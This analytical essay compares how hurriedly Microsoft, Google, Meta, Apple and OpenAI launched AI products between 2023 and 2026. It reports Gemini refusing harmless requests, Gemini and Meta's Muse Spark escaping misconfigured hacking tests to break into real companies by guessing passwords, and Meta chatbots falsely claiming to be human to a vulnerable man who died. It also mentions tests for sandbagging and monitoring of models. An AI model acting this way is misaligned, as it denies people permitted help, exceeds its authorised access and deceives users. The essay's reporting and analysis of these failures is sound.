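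A better argument for the launch is that it helped Microsoft sell AI in its other businesses. In *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race*, Meyer (2023) reported in October that revenue from Azure, the company's cloud business, had grown 29 percent, and attributed this to customers' enthusiasm for its AI features. He thought Microsoft had benefited from being willing to release AI before fixing faults such as invented facts. The publicity around Bing may have helped, but Azure's customers were buying OpenAI's models for their own use, and launching Bing Chat in May instead of February would probably have changed few of their decisions.

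Sydney also embarrassed Microsoft for years. At a live recording of the podcast Hard Fork in June 2026, Roose told Nadella that he had not regularly used a Microsoft AI product since one of them tried to break up his marriage. According to the unofficial transcript, *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy* (2026), Nadella replied, "Those were the days when we didn't think about a world without guard rails." He may have been admitting that the early product lacked safeguards, but the wording is unclear.

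### Bing Chat and the five signs of a rushed launch

Emergency repairs are the most obvious of the five signs of hurry in Bing Chat's launch. Microsoft had planned a limited release, so a few quick fixes would have been normal, but it had not planned to limit chat, its main new feature, to five turns per session after ten days. Google's Bard needed no similar repairs.

Microsoft also had warnings of serious defects. OpenAI had reportedly told it to expect bizarre answers, and Gupta, a user in India, had posted a detailed description of the chatbot's hostility. The people who decided on the launch may never have seen Gupta's post. They had less excuse for ignoring OpenAI's warning, because OpenAI had built the model and knew it better than anyone at Microsoft.

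Microsoft's cuts to safety staff are clearer than Google's. Microsoft reassigned most of its Ethics and Society team four months before the launch and laid off the rest about five weeks after it. Hundreds of other safety staff stayed, so Microsoft reduced the work without abandoning it, but the cuts affected people assigned to Bing Chat.

The evidence that Microsoft overruled a review is weaker than the evidence that Google did so for Bard. Microsoft skipped the joint board's review before the test in India, but a predecessor of that board reportedly approved the February product. Nobody has described a Microsoft reviewer who recommended against the launch and was overruled, as two of Google's reviewers were. OpenAI gave Microsoft advice, but it was a partner with no known power to stop the company.

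No one has reported that Microsoft dropped a plan for longer testing, and it had at least five months to prepare after Nadella first saw the model in the summer of 2022. Its testing may still have been short by OpenAI's standard. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it under its own name on 14 March, five weeks after Microsoft put an earlier version into Bing.

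## Google's launches after the emergency, 2024 to 2026

Google did not slow down much once it had products of its own and its profits were rising again, which suggests that it had not rushed Bard only because ChatGPT took it by surprise. In 2024 it withdrew a new image tool and had to repair a new search feature soon after launch, and in 2025 it released its best model three weeks before the document describing the model's safety tests. But Google also wrote formal rules for the most severe risks in these years, and by late 2026 it had published a long safety report for a major new model. Haste did not cause every failure, since some came from design faults that another few months of the same testing would probably have missed.

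### Gemini's pictures of people

By February 2024 Google had renamed Bard to Gemini and added a feature that draws pictures on request, including of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon posted images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complained that Gemini seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google suspended the feature on 22 February (Morris, 2024). Prabhakar Raghavan, who oversaw search, apologized the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had launched the feature three weeks earlier and was pausing pictures of people while it worked on accuracy.

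An image generator that learns from existing pictures tends to repeat their imbalances, for example by drawing nearly every doctor as a man. Google had adjusted Gemini to show a range of people instead. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes Raghavan's explanation that the adjustment "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as the soldiers. Separately, the model had become "way more cautious" over time, so it refused harmless requests.

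Both faults lay in the safeguards. The episode suggests hurried testing, but it does not show that Google was indifferent to harm, since the company had worked to prevent one kind of offensive picture and produced another. Asking Gemini for pictures of a few historical figures before the launch would have revealed the first fault, and a final round of ordinary requests would have revealed the second, even if the model had behaved well in earlier tests. More time would have helped only if Google's testers had checked for too much correction as well as too little, which they may not have thought to do. No one has reported an internal warning against this launch like the one Google's reviewers gave about Bard.

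### Glue and rocks at the top of the search page

In May 2024 Google announced at its developer conference that everyone in the United States would get AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model and placed above the usual list of links. Within days they were being mocked internationally. AI Overviews suggested putting nontoxic glue in pizza and gasoline in spaghetti, and stated that only 17 American presidents had been white, according to Platformer's *Google's AI search setback*. Platformer also confirmed that the feature was recommending eating one to three rocks a day, an idea taken from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Indicator reported that AI Overviews had misidentified poisonous mushrooms and given wrong advice on treating a rattlesnake bite.

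Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, responded at the end of the month in Google's *AI Overviews*, writing that users were more satisfied with their results than before and that many of the circulating screenshots were fakes. She explained that practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the answer went viral. Few serious pages discuss the question, which left what she called a "data void", and the satirical article had also appeared on a geological software company's website, as Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* records.

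Her explanation fits how such a system works. The search engine finds pages that match the question, and the language model summarizes them. If the only close match is a joke, an accurate summary can still be absurd. Google's researchers had known since LaMDA that it matters whether a claim's source is authoritative. Willison (2024), in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, called gullibility a basic trait of all large language models and thought Google's feature had no way to detect that it should not repeat jokes from The Onion or Reddit.

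Reid also said that Google had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview, according to Search Engine Roundtable. That figure covers policy violations, not false answers, so it doesn't measure how often AI Overviews misled people. A summary that gets the number of white presidents wrong is a serious failure for a search engine whether or not it breaks a content rule.

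Haste is a poor explanation for most of these errors. Google had already run the feature as a public experiment for a year, under the name Search Generative Experience. 9to5Google (2024) noticed that the summaries seemed to appear less often at launch than they had in the trial. A second year of the same trial might not have revealed the answer about rocks, since hardly anyone was asking the question. The weakness was in the design, and Google had faced similar problems before with featured snippets, the short extracts it displays above its search results. Indicator's author had written about those problems seven years earlier.

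The answers about mushrooms and snakebite are harder to excuse. People ask search engines about both, and a tester could easily have thought of them. Google could have kept AI Overviews away from questions about poisons and emergencies until it trusted the answers, which would have reduced the feature's coverage without delaying its launch. In December 2022 the company had reserved its strictest standard for search, but seventeen months later it gave the most prominent place on the page to a system that could not recognize satire.

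### Brin's memo

Sergey Brin, whom Pichai had called back during the code red, wanted Google to move even faster. In February 2025 he sent a memo to hundreds of employees at Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the original New York Times report, he recommended being in the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity". He warned that working longer could cause burnout, but complained that a small number of people did the bare minimum and demoralized everyone else.

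The Verge printed the full text a day later in *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*. Brin used "nanny products" to mean products that restrict their users too much. He thought Google could win the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) if its staff worked harder and trusted users more.

Part of the memo's criticism was fair. A year earlier Gemini had refused harmless requests, and blocking ordinary questions protects nobody. Longer hours could also go into testing. But an engineer who reads such a memo from a founder learns that over-restriction will get noticed, and has to be more confident before proposing a new safeguard. Nobody has linked the memo to a particular decision at Google. Still, Brin wrote it more than two years after ChatGPT appeared, so the pressure could no longer be described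 as a reaction to a surprise.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing model card

On 25 March 2025, about a month after the memo, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and said it beat competing models on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card with it, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, limits and risks. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published the card a week later.

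The six-page card came three weeks after the release. Fortune reported that one expert on AI governance called it "meager" and "worrisome". Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told reporters that it gave too little information, too late, to check whether Google was keeping its public promises on safety. Thomas Woodside, of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that Google had last published results of tests for dangerous capabilities in June 2024, for a model announced that February. Dataconomy (2025), which carried both comments, added that Google had not yet issued a report for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model it had just announced.

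In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international pledge, a set of commitments that AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The campaign group PauseAI UK organized their open letter, whose signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights. In the letter, which they shared first with TIME, they wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". They also called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Fortune, 2025).

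Google replied that the March release had been experimental. Its model card partly supports this, since the first version called the model a preview and a later one renamed it "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" to distinguish it from a newer preview. But the "experimental" label was a poor guide to people's exposure to risk, because the public could use the model either way. Google had used the same label to excuse Bard's faults two years earlier.

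The campaigners' letter overstated the charge of a broken promise. A commitment to report publicly on a model's capabilities does not necessarily require a report on the day of release, and Google did publish one three weeks late. The campaigners had a better case on a different commitment, about whether governments and other outsiders take part in testing. According to a timeline by PauseAI, Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card in late April without naming them. Reporters had asked whether any government was involved, and Google had not told them.

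If Google's account is accurate, its haste affected its reporting but not its testing. The company had its results before the launch, and nothing about the model's design prevented it from finishing the six-page card by then or releasing the model three weeks later. Without the card, outsiders had to take the testing on trust during the weeks when they were most curious about the model.

### Rules for the most severe risks

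Meanwhile, Google was writing more ambitious rules. It published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, the same week it launched AI Overviews. Google DeepMind lists three later revisions, in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers only severe risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Google first defines capability levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without added protections. It then tests its models throughout their development to see whether any has reached such a level, and prepares protections in advance. According to a summary in the AI Agent Index, Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not crossed its thresholds for acting autonomously or for the kind of reasoning a model would need to deceive its overseers.

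None of this would have stopped the glue advice or the images of soldiers, because a false cooking tip falls far short of the framework's definition of a severe risk. Google's researchers also studied more ordinary harms. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) described the methods of a Google DeepMind team and called the evaluation of advanced models a "critical but developing field". It appeared in April 2024, a month before AI Overviews. Google was therefore putting money and skilled people into safety while launching products with avoidable faults. What one part of the company learned did not always reach the people in another part who decided when to launch.

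The framework also leaves a lot to Google's judgment, since the company sets the levels, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. In its November 2025 evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, Google acknowledged that its estimates of how much harm the misuse of a model might cause were "highly uncertain" because little historical data exists.

Google's safety reporting improved with Gemini 3 Pro. The company released the model card and safety results along with the model, and stated in *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that the card contained more essential information than earlier ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave Google credit for this on his Substack, thezvi, but was disappointed that it still did not name its external testers. He saw no reason why the testers couldn't confirm the basic facts on release day, even if their full reports took longer.

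### Gemini breaks into three companies

In May 2026 the security company Irregular tested how well Gemini models could hack. Irregular had planned a contest in which the model would break into systems set up for the test, but it misconfigured the test and gave Gemini access to the open internet. Gemini then entered the systems of three real companies. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that in one case the model guessed passwords until it got in.

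Google's vice-president of security engineering told the Journal that Gemini had found public information online and guessed the login details of three websites it treated as part of the test. Kerns (2026) wrote in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google confirmed the Journal's account and that the model reportedly retrieved no data. In *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Moon (2026) also attributed the incident to the testing partner's mistake.

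Critics want AI companies to run tests like this one, and Google had not rushed anything out to the public. More time would not have helped, because the test was unsafe once Irregular connected it to the internet. But Google's explanation leaves out a fault in the model. A human tester who had to guess passwords for an unfamiliar company's website would be expected to stop and check whether the site was part of the exercise. Gemini did not, and configuring the test correctly would have hidden this fault without fixing it.

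Google was slow to disclose the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents over the summer, but Google's became public only when the Journal reported it on 18 September, about four months after it happened. TechSpot criticized Google for keeping it quiet in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Google may have wanted to finish its investigation or protect the companies involved. It showed the same weakness here as with the model card in 2025, since it could do the safety work and still be slow to tell the public about it.

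### The Gemini 4 models

Twelve days after the Journal's report, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, the first of its newest models (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google gave it first to cybersecurity defenders so that they could look for weaknesses before attackers had the same tool (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, in a second post also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*).

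This time Google had its safety documents ready for the launch. Argon's model card is dated the same day, and two of Google's safety leaders published an account of their approach, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), two hours after the launch post. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It covers weapons, hacking and manipulation, and includes independent external testing in each area. Google also examined whether the model can tell that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. It found that Argon was automating some parts of AI research but not greatly speeding up the process as a whole.

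Google's description of Gemini 4 also covers the kind of failure that occurred in May. Google DeepMind says it is sealing off its test environments before high-risk evaluations, and that it monitors Argon's reasoning and actions and stops the model when necessary. Both measures would have been useful when Gemini was guessing passwords, although Google does not cite that incident as the reason for them.

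The improvement did not clearly extend to the next model. Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced Carbon on 28 October in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, describing it as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity skills. Google released it to consumers and businesses thirteen days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). On 23 November, nearly two weeks after the release, the index in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* still had no separate entry for Carbon, and Google had last updated Argon's entry before announcing Carbon.

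Carbon's missing card matters more than one for a minor update would, because Argon's results are an unreliable guide to what Carbon can do. On ExploitGym, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks Google uses, Carbon scored 54.8 percent and Argon 42.0 percent. Google may have tested Carbon thoroughly and documented it somewhere else. But by the end of November, two months after announcing the first Gemini 4 model, Google was listing four. At that pace, a thorough report on one model can be out of date within weeks.

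### Richer, with less cash to spare

Alphabet could have afforded to go more slowly. The figures below compare its third quarters of 2025 and 2026. They come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and the Chinese news site ifeng's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). The 2025 operating income is calculated from the 30 percent rise that Xinhua reported.

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
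|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $102.3 billion | $127.6 billion |
| Operating income | about $31.2 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Operating margin | about 30.5% | 31.8% |
| Gain or loss on shares in other companies | $10.7 billion gain | $8.7 billion loss |
| Net income | $35.0 billion | $26.5 billion |

Net income fell because Alphabet's shares in other companies lost value. Those holdings, which include stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, had produced a gain of $99 billion in the previous quarter, so operating income gives a steadier picture of the business. Alphabet's operating income for these three months was more than half its total for all of 2022.

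The threat that chatbots posed to Google's search business, which had set off the code red, had also faded. Revenue from search and related products rose 12 percent to $63.4 billion, and Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. The Gemini app had a billion users. If Google had been hurrying only to protect search, it now had little reason to hurry.

By October 2026, Alphabet had taken on large new obligations. Fortune reported that month, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, that Alphabet planned capital spending of up to $205 billion for the year, more than six times the 2022 figure. Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3, slower than 11% over*. That is more than six and a half years of operating income at the third quarter's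 rate. The Next Web also reported in October, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, that the boom had pushed Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, below zero. It was about $60 billion in 2022.

Alphabet's profits grew, but its financial slack shrank because its managers had committed the money to data centers and equipment. The reduced slack can't explain the launches of the image generator or AI Overviews, which came before spending reached anything near this level. The spending does make waiting more expensive now, since equipment that Google has already paid for earns nothing while a finished model sits unreleased. Investors were also impatient. On the day Alphabet reported a 30 percent rise in operating income, its shares fell about 10 percent in after-hours trading because revenue and adjusted earnings per share were below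 expectations.

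## Meta and Apple, two other rich companies that chose differently

Google and Microsoft both hurried, so comparing them cannot show how much their wealth had to do with it. Meta and Apple were also highly profitable, but they behaved very differently from each other. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released companion chatbots despite objections from its safety staff. Apple announced a much better version of Siri, its voice assistant, and then delayed its release for more than a year.

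### Galactica

On 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists. Its training data included 48 million scientific papers. According to VentureBeat (2023), Meta promised that it could summarize research, solve math problems and write wiki articles. Users soon found that it produced plausible but false scientific text, and Meta took the demo down on 17 November.

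An MIT Technology Review report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, blamed hubris, since a large body of research had already described this flaw. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the critics in a tweet that Stuff (2022) reproduced: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" According to The Conversation, Meta left the model's code available for anyone to use, so it had removed only the easiest way to try Galactica.

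Meta set a lower standard for a public demo than Google, which was still keeping LaMDA to itself. Meta was not reacting to a rival's success, and a tool for scientists posed no threat to its advertising business. But Meta took the demo down quickly, and although ChatGPT also stated falsehoods with confidence, OpenAI left it online.

### Companion chatbots and the rules for children

In February 2023 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a new product group to "turbocharge" the company's work on generative AI. Prakash (2023) reported that one of the group's aims was to develop AI "personas". That autumn Meta introduced 28 characters, many of them linked to celebrities. It also dissolved its Responsible AI unit late that year, a few months before it released chatbots designed for companionship.

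Reuters later obtained Meta's internal rules for staff and contractors on what these chatbots could say. In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Horwitz (2025) reported that the document, more than 200 pages long, allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and gave sample replies for romantic role play with a minor. Meta's chatbots were open to users from the age of 13. Another rule let a chatbot describe healing crystals as a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer, because no policy required information to be accurate. However, chats began with a warning that messages might be wrong.

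Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the rules, as did its chief ethicist, according to Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carried a Reuters report. At Google, a manager removed the recommendation of two reviewers who objected to Bard, whereas at Meta, people whose job included catching such problems approved rules that permitted them. A company can review its rules thoroughly and still get a bad result if the reviewers apply a low standard.

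Horwitz also reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had been failing since a stroke. Big sis Billie, a chatbot character Meta itself had created, flirted with him on Facebook Messenger, assured him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he set out to meet it, fell on the way to the train and died three days later. His daughter thought he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not insisted it was real. Meta's rules did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be human or proposing to meet, though banning both would have required no new research. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found Big sis Billie still suggesting dates.

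Two people who had worked on Meta's AI products told Horwitz that Zuckerberg scolded product managers in 2024 for moving too cautiously on digital companions. They said he was unhappy that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone confirmed that the document was genuine. He said the passages on children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Meta kept the rules that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, US senator Hawley (2025) complained that the company had retracted rules only once they became public. He ordered Meta to preserve its records for an investigation.

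Stone's explanation is hard to accept in full, because so many departments had approved the document that an oversight seems unlikely. Meta also had an earlier chance to correct it, when The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that the chatbots would engage in sexual role play with minors and that staff in several departments had raised concerns. Meta changed the chatbots' behavior in response, according to Nusca (2025), but the rule permitting romantic conversations with children was still in the document four months later.

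### What the court documents added

More of the internal argument became public in January 2026, when a New Mexico court released e-mails and messages that the state's attorney general had obtained in a lawsuit against Meta. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described them. They date from early 2024, around the time of the chatbots' release.

Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots with underage personas. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that her staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, who ran global policy, worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual conversation, and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that.

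Zuckerberg sided with the safety staff on some points. According to one employee's message, he thought adults should not have romances with underage characters and the chatbots should not hold sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers. But according to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its policy as a matter of choice and "non-censorship". In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, "stating Mark decision".

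Zuckerberg wrote none of the released documents. Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking and pointed out that even these documents showed Zuckerberg asking for limits. Daring Fireball's *Meta's Response to Reuters Report on 'Romance AI Chatbots' for Teenagers* (2026) quoted the blogger's friend, who had spent a career at a large company, as warning that a middle manager's claim about what the chief executive said is not the same as the chief executive saying it. That is a good objection to the story about parental controls, which relies on an employee repeating what managers had said. The evidence that Zuckerberg wanted looser rules is stronger, because a summary written at the time agrees with what two people separately told Reuters. Whoever made the decision, Meta released the companions to teenagers without parental controls.

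Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions shortly before the documents came out, and said it would build a new version. In March 2026 the New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the dangers its platforms posed to children and ordered it to pay $375 million, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026). The case was mainly about Facebook and Instagram, and Meta said it would appeal.

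Meta's wealth probably made that verdict easier to bear, because a company can spend its surplus on penalties as easily as on caution. Another of Horwitz's investigations found that in late 2024 Meta projected $16 billion in revenue from ads for scams and banned goods, about a tenth of its total for the year. That puts total revenue at around $160 billion, or more than $375 million on an average day.

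Meta had a different kind of failure in August 2026, when its Muse Spark model broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, Gold reported for CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta said that Irregular, the outside tester also involved in Gemini's break-ins, had accidentally given the model internet access. The company told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full account. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are far less profitable than Meta, had already disclosed similar break-ins by their own models, so neither wealth nor the lack of it seems to explain these accidents.

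### Apple's false headlines

Apple was slower than the other large technology companies. It announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers, in June 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared, and then postponed the first batch of features.

One feature condensed a phone's notifications into short summaries. In December 2024 it sent some iPhone users a false alert, under the BBC's logo, that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false alerts, one that Luke Littler had won a darts final he had not yet played and another that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

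The BBC complained in December, and Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. The update would have told readers where a false headline came from but would not have corrected it. After more criticism, Apple switched the summaries off for all news and entertainment apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (2025). The feature was optional and worked only on the latest iPhones, so the errors reached fewer people than they might have. Still, Apple had put invented news under another organization's name and taken weeks to answer the complaint, so it is hard to attribute its later delay to an unusually careful company culture.

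### Why Apple postponed Siri

In 2024 Apple also promised that Siri would be able to search a user's messages and e-mails, understand what was on the screen and carry out tasks inside apps. On 7 March 2025 it postponed these features. "It's going to take us longer than we thought," it said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri* (2025). Silicon UK's *Apple Confirms AI Improvements to Siri Delayed To 2026* noted that Apple gave no reason.

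Robby Walker, the senior director in charge of Siri, was more open with his staff at a meeting that month, according to a Bloomberg report that The Edge Malaysia reprinted as *Apple's Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025). He said the features worked properly only between two-thirds and 80 percent of the time, so someone who made ten requests a day could expect two or three to fail. He said they were not ready for the public, "even though our competitors might have launched them in this state or worse", and thought some employees might be relieved.

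Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave a similar account in public that June. He said in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025) that Apple had been developing two designs. Apple demonstrated the first in 2024 and spent months improving it, but could not reach the quality customers expected, so it moved to the second. *Craig Federighi confirms Apple's first attempt at an AI Siri wasn't good enough* reports that he also told The Wall Street Journal that Apple had wanted Siri to be "really, really reliable" and had not managed that in time.

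A year later Mike Rockwell, who had run Siri since March 2025, described the first version more kindly. "We had it working," he said in 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, but he added that it had not delivered the experience Apple wanted. He also said Apple rebuilt Siri from the ground up, whereas Federighi had told Ulanoff that the second design was not a fresh start. Walker's figures are the best evidence of the product's state, because he gave them privately and had no reason to make his team's work look worse than it was.

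These executives said Apple had delayed Siri because of its quality, and none said the delay was meant to protect anyone from harm. By Walker's figures, the product often did not work. Quality and safety do overlap in software that can send e-mail, since a message to the wrong person can do real damage. Ulanoff had suspected a conflict between AI and Apple's commitment to privacy, but he called this guesswork, and Federighi's explanation was about design. Apple also treated the delay as a failure. Tim Cook, then chief executive, had reportedly lost confidence in the ability of his head of AI, John Giannandrea, to deliver products, and gave Siri to Rockwell (Fortune (2025)). Cook would have had little reason to do so if Giannandrea had been holding back a finished product for safety.

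### The Siri that Apple released

Apple presented the new assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. *Apple unveils new Siri AI, dedicated app, and enhanced Apple Intelligence features* (Hall, 2026) reported that Apple had developed it in collaboration with Google's Gemini. Federighi used the occasion to criticize companies that "appear to be racing forward" with AI for its own sake, according to Fortune (2026). But Apple had itself been rushing to finish the earlier version for spring 2025, Bloomberg reported. Axios (2026) headlined its article on the new assistant *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late*.

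Developers could test Siri AI immediately, and the public got it on 14 September, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context, Onscreen Awareness* (2026). Apple still called it a beta, an unfinished version for people to try. Siri AI worked only in English at first, and Apple added more languages on 26 October.

Apple also left out some countries for legal reasons. In its announcement, Apple (2026) said Siri AI would not be available in China while it worked through regulatory requirements. iPhone and iPad users in the European Union also had to wait. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and said regulators had rejected every solution Apple proposed for supporting rival assistants safely, though this is only Apple's side of the dispute. Apple did release Siri AI for Macs in the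 EU, so it evidently did not consider the assistant itself too dangerous for European users.

### What each company had at stake

Chatbots threatened Meta's main income much less directly than Google's. Meta sells advertising alongside other people's posts and videos, which a chatbot that answers questions does not replace. A chatbot could even increase the time people spend on Facebook and Instagram. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the chatbot rules reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Alison Lee, who had worked in the Responsible AI division, said social media companies have long encouraged people to use their products more to raise advertising revenue. A flirtatious chatbot suits that business better than a dull one, so safety restrictions had a commercial cost even though no rival was taking Meta's customers. Meta's motive was closer to Microsoft's hope of gaining on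 Google than to Google's fear of losing its search business.

Apple earns most of its money from devices, above all the iPhone. People who prefer ChatGPT to Siri still need a device to run it on, and Apple was already benefiting from AI through its App Store, according to Stratechery, a newsletter on technology and business. The longer-term danger, also according to Stratechery, is that AI could make Apple's combination of hardware and software matter less, but in March 2025 that was still a distant prospect. Apple's shares had fallen 16 percent since the start of the year, but most technology shares were falling too, so the drop is weak evidence of what investors thought of Siri.

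Apple was less patient when phone sales were directly involved. The iPhone 16 had few other major changes, so in 2024 Apple made the new Siri one of its main selling points and advertised it on television. Bloomberg reported that the company had only a barely working prototype when it first showed the features. Walker told his staff that promoting the features so early had made the delay worse. Apple held the assistant back because it was unreliable, but some customers had already bought the phone because of it.

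The delay supports the weak form of the slack claim, that money makes caution possible. Apple could drop a version it had spent months improving and pay its engineers to build another, which a startup with Siri as its only product could hardly have done. But money did not get Siri finished on time. Walker said other projects had become more urgent and Apple would have to make trade-offs, so even a very rich company can be short of engineers' time.

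The strong form of the claim, that enough money will make a company wait, has much less support. Walker's remark about competitors suggests that Apple's standard was higher than theirs. But the features failed up to a third of the time, and few phone buyers would have left because Siri was late, so Apple lost little by keeping to that standard. Apple did not have to hold back a working assistant while losing iPhone sales to a rival, which would have been a much harder test.

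## OpenAI's code red and the loss-making developers

OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both depended heavily on investors' money, score better than Google and Meta in several recent comparisons of safety practice. If a lack of money made companies careless, the developers that lose money should be the least careful in the industry. OpenAI partly fits that pattern, since it squeezed the safety tests of one model into a week and declared its own code red in December 2025 because of competition from Google.

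### Leike's e-mail to the board

Some time after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Jan Leike, one of its leading safety researchers, e-mailed members of the board. "We are prioritizing the product and revenue above all else," he wrote. Research into more capable AI came second, he said, and safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) came third. He added that companies like Google were learning to "deploy faster and ignore safety problems".

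Leike had a reason to complain, since his field was competing for OpenAI's resources, but he was writing privately to the people who could act on his complaint. His remark about Google was an outsider's impression, though it fits the experience of Google's reviewers with Bard that spring. If he was right, Google, a very rich company, had followed the pace set by OpenAI, which was losing money.

A few months later OpenAI set up a team under Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it actually received 1 to 2 percent, which OpenAI disputes. Researchers believed the company was keeping its better chips for work that made money. If so, scarcity did hurt safety research at OpenAI. But the company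 had the chips when it made the promise, so it could have kept its word by giving its products less computing power.

### One week to test GPT-4o

The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply a new "preparedness" procedure for catastrophic risks, which it defined as harm to many people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the procedure, testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and a Safety Advisory Group receives a scorecard of the risks and advises the company's leaders.

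The testers did all of this in one week, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal republished. Three people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and some safety staff felt pressure to meet it. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. In April, he had agreed with company leaders that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already checked. A spokesperson denied cutting corners, said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and promised more time in future.

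The fallback plan was a sensible precaution, and the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. Nobody has reported that an OpenAI reviewer advised against the release, as two Google reviewers did with Bard. Still, OpenAI had cut testing short by its own staff's standards, and it had warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

OpenAI was willing to pay for more testing per day but not to move the date, so money was not the main constraint. It spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators in several cities ready to start as soon as the model arrived.

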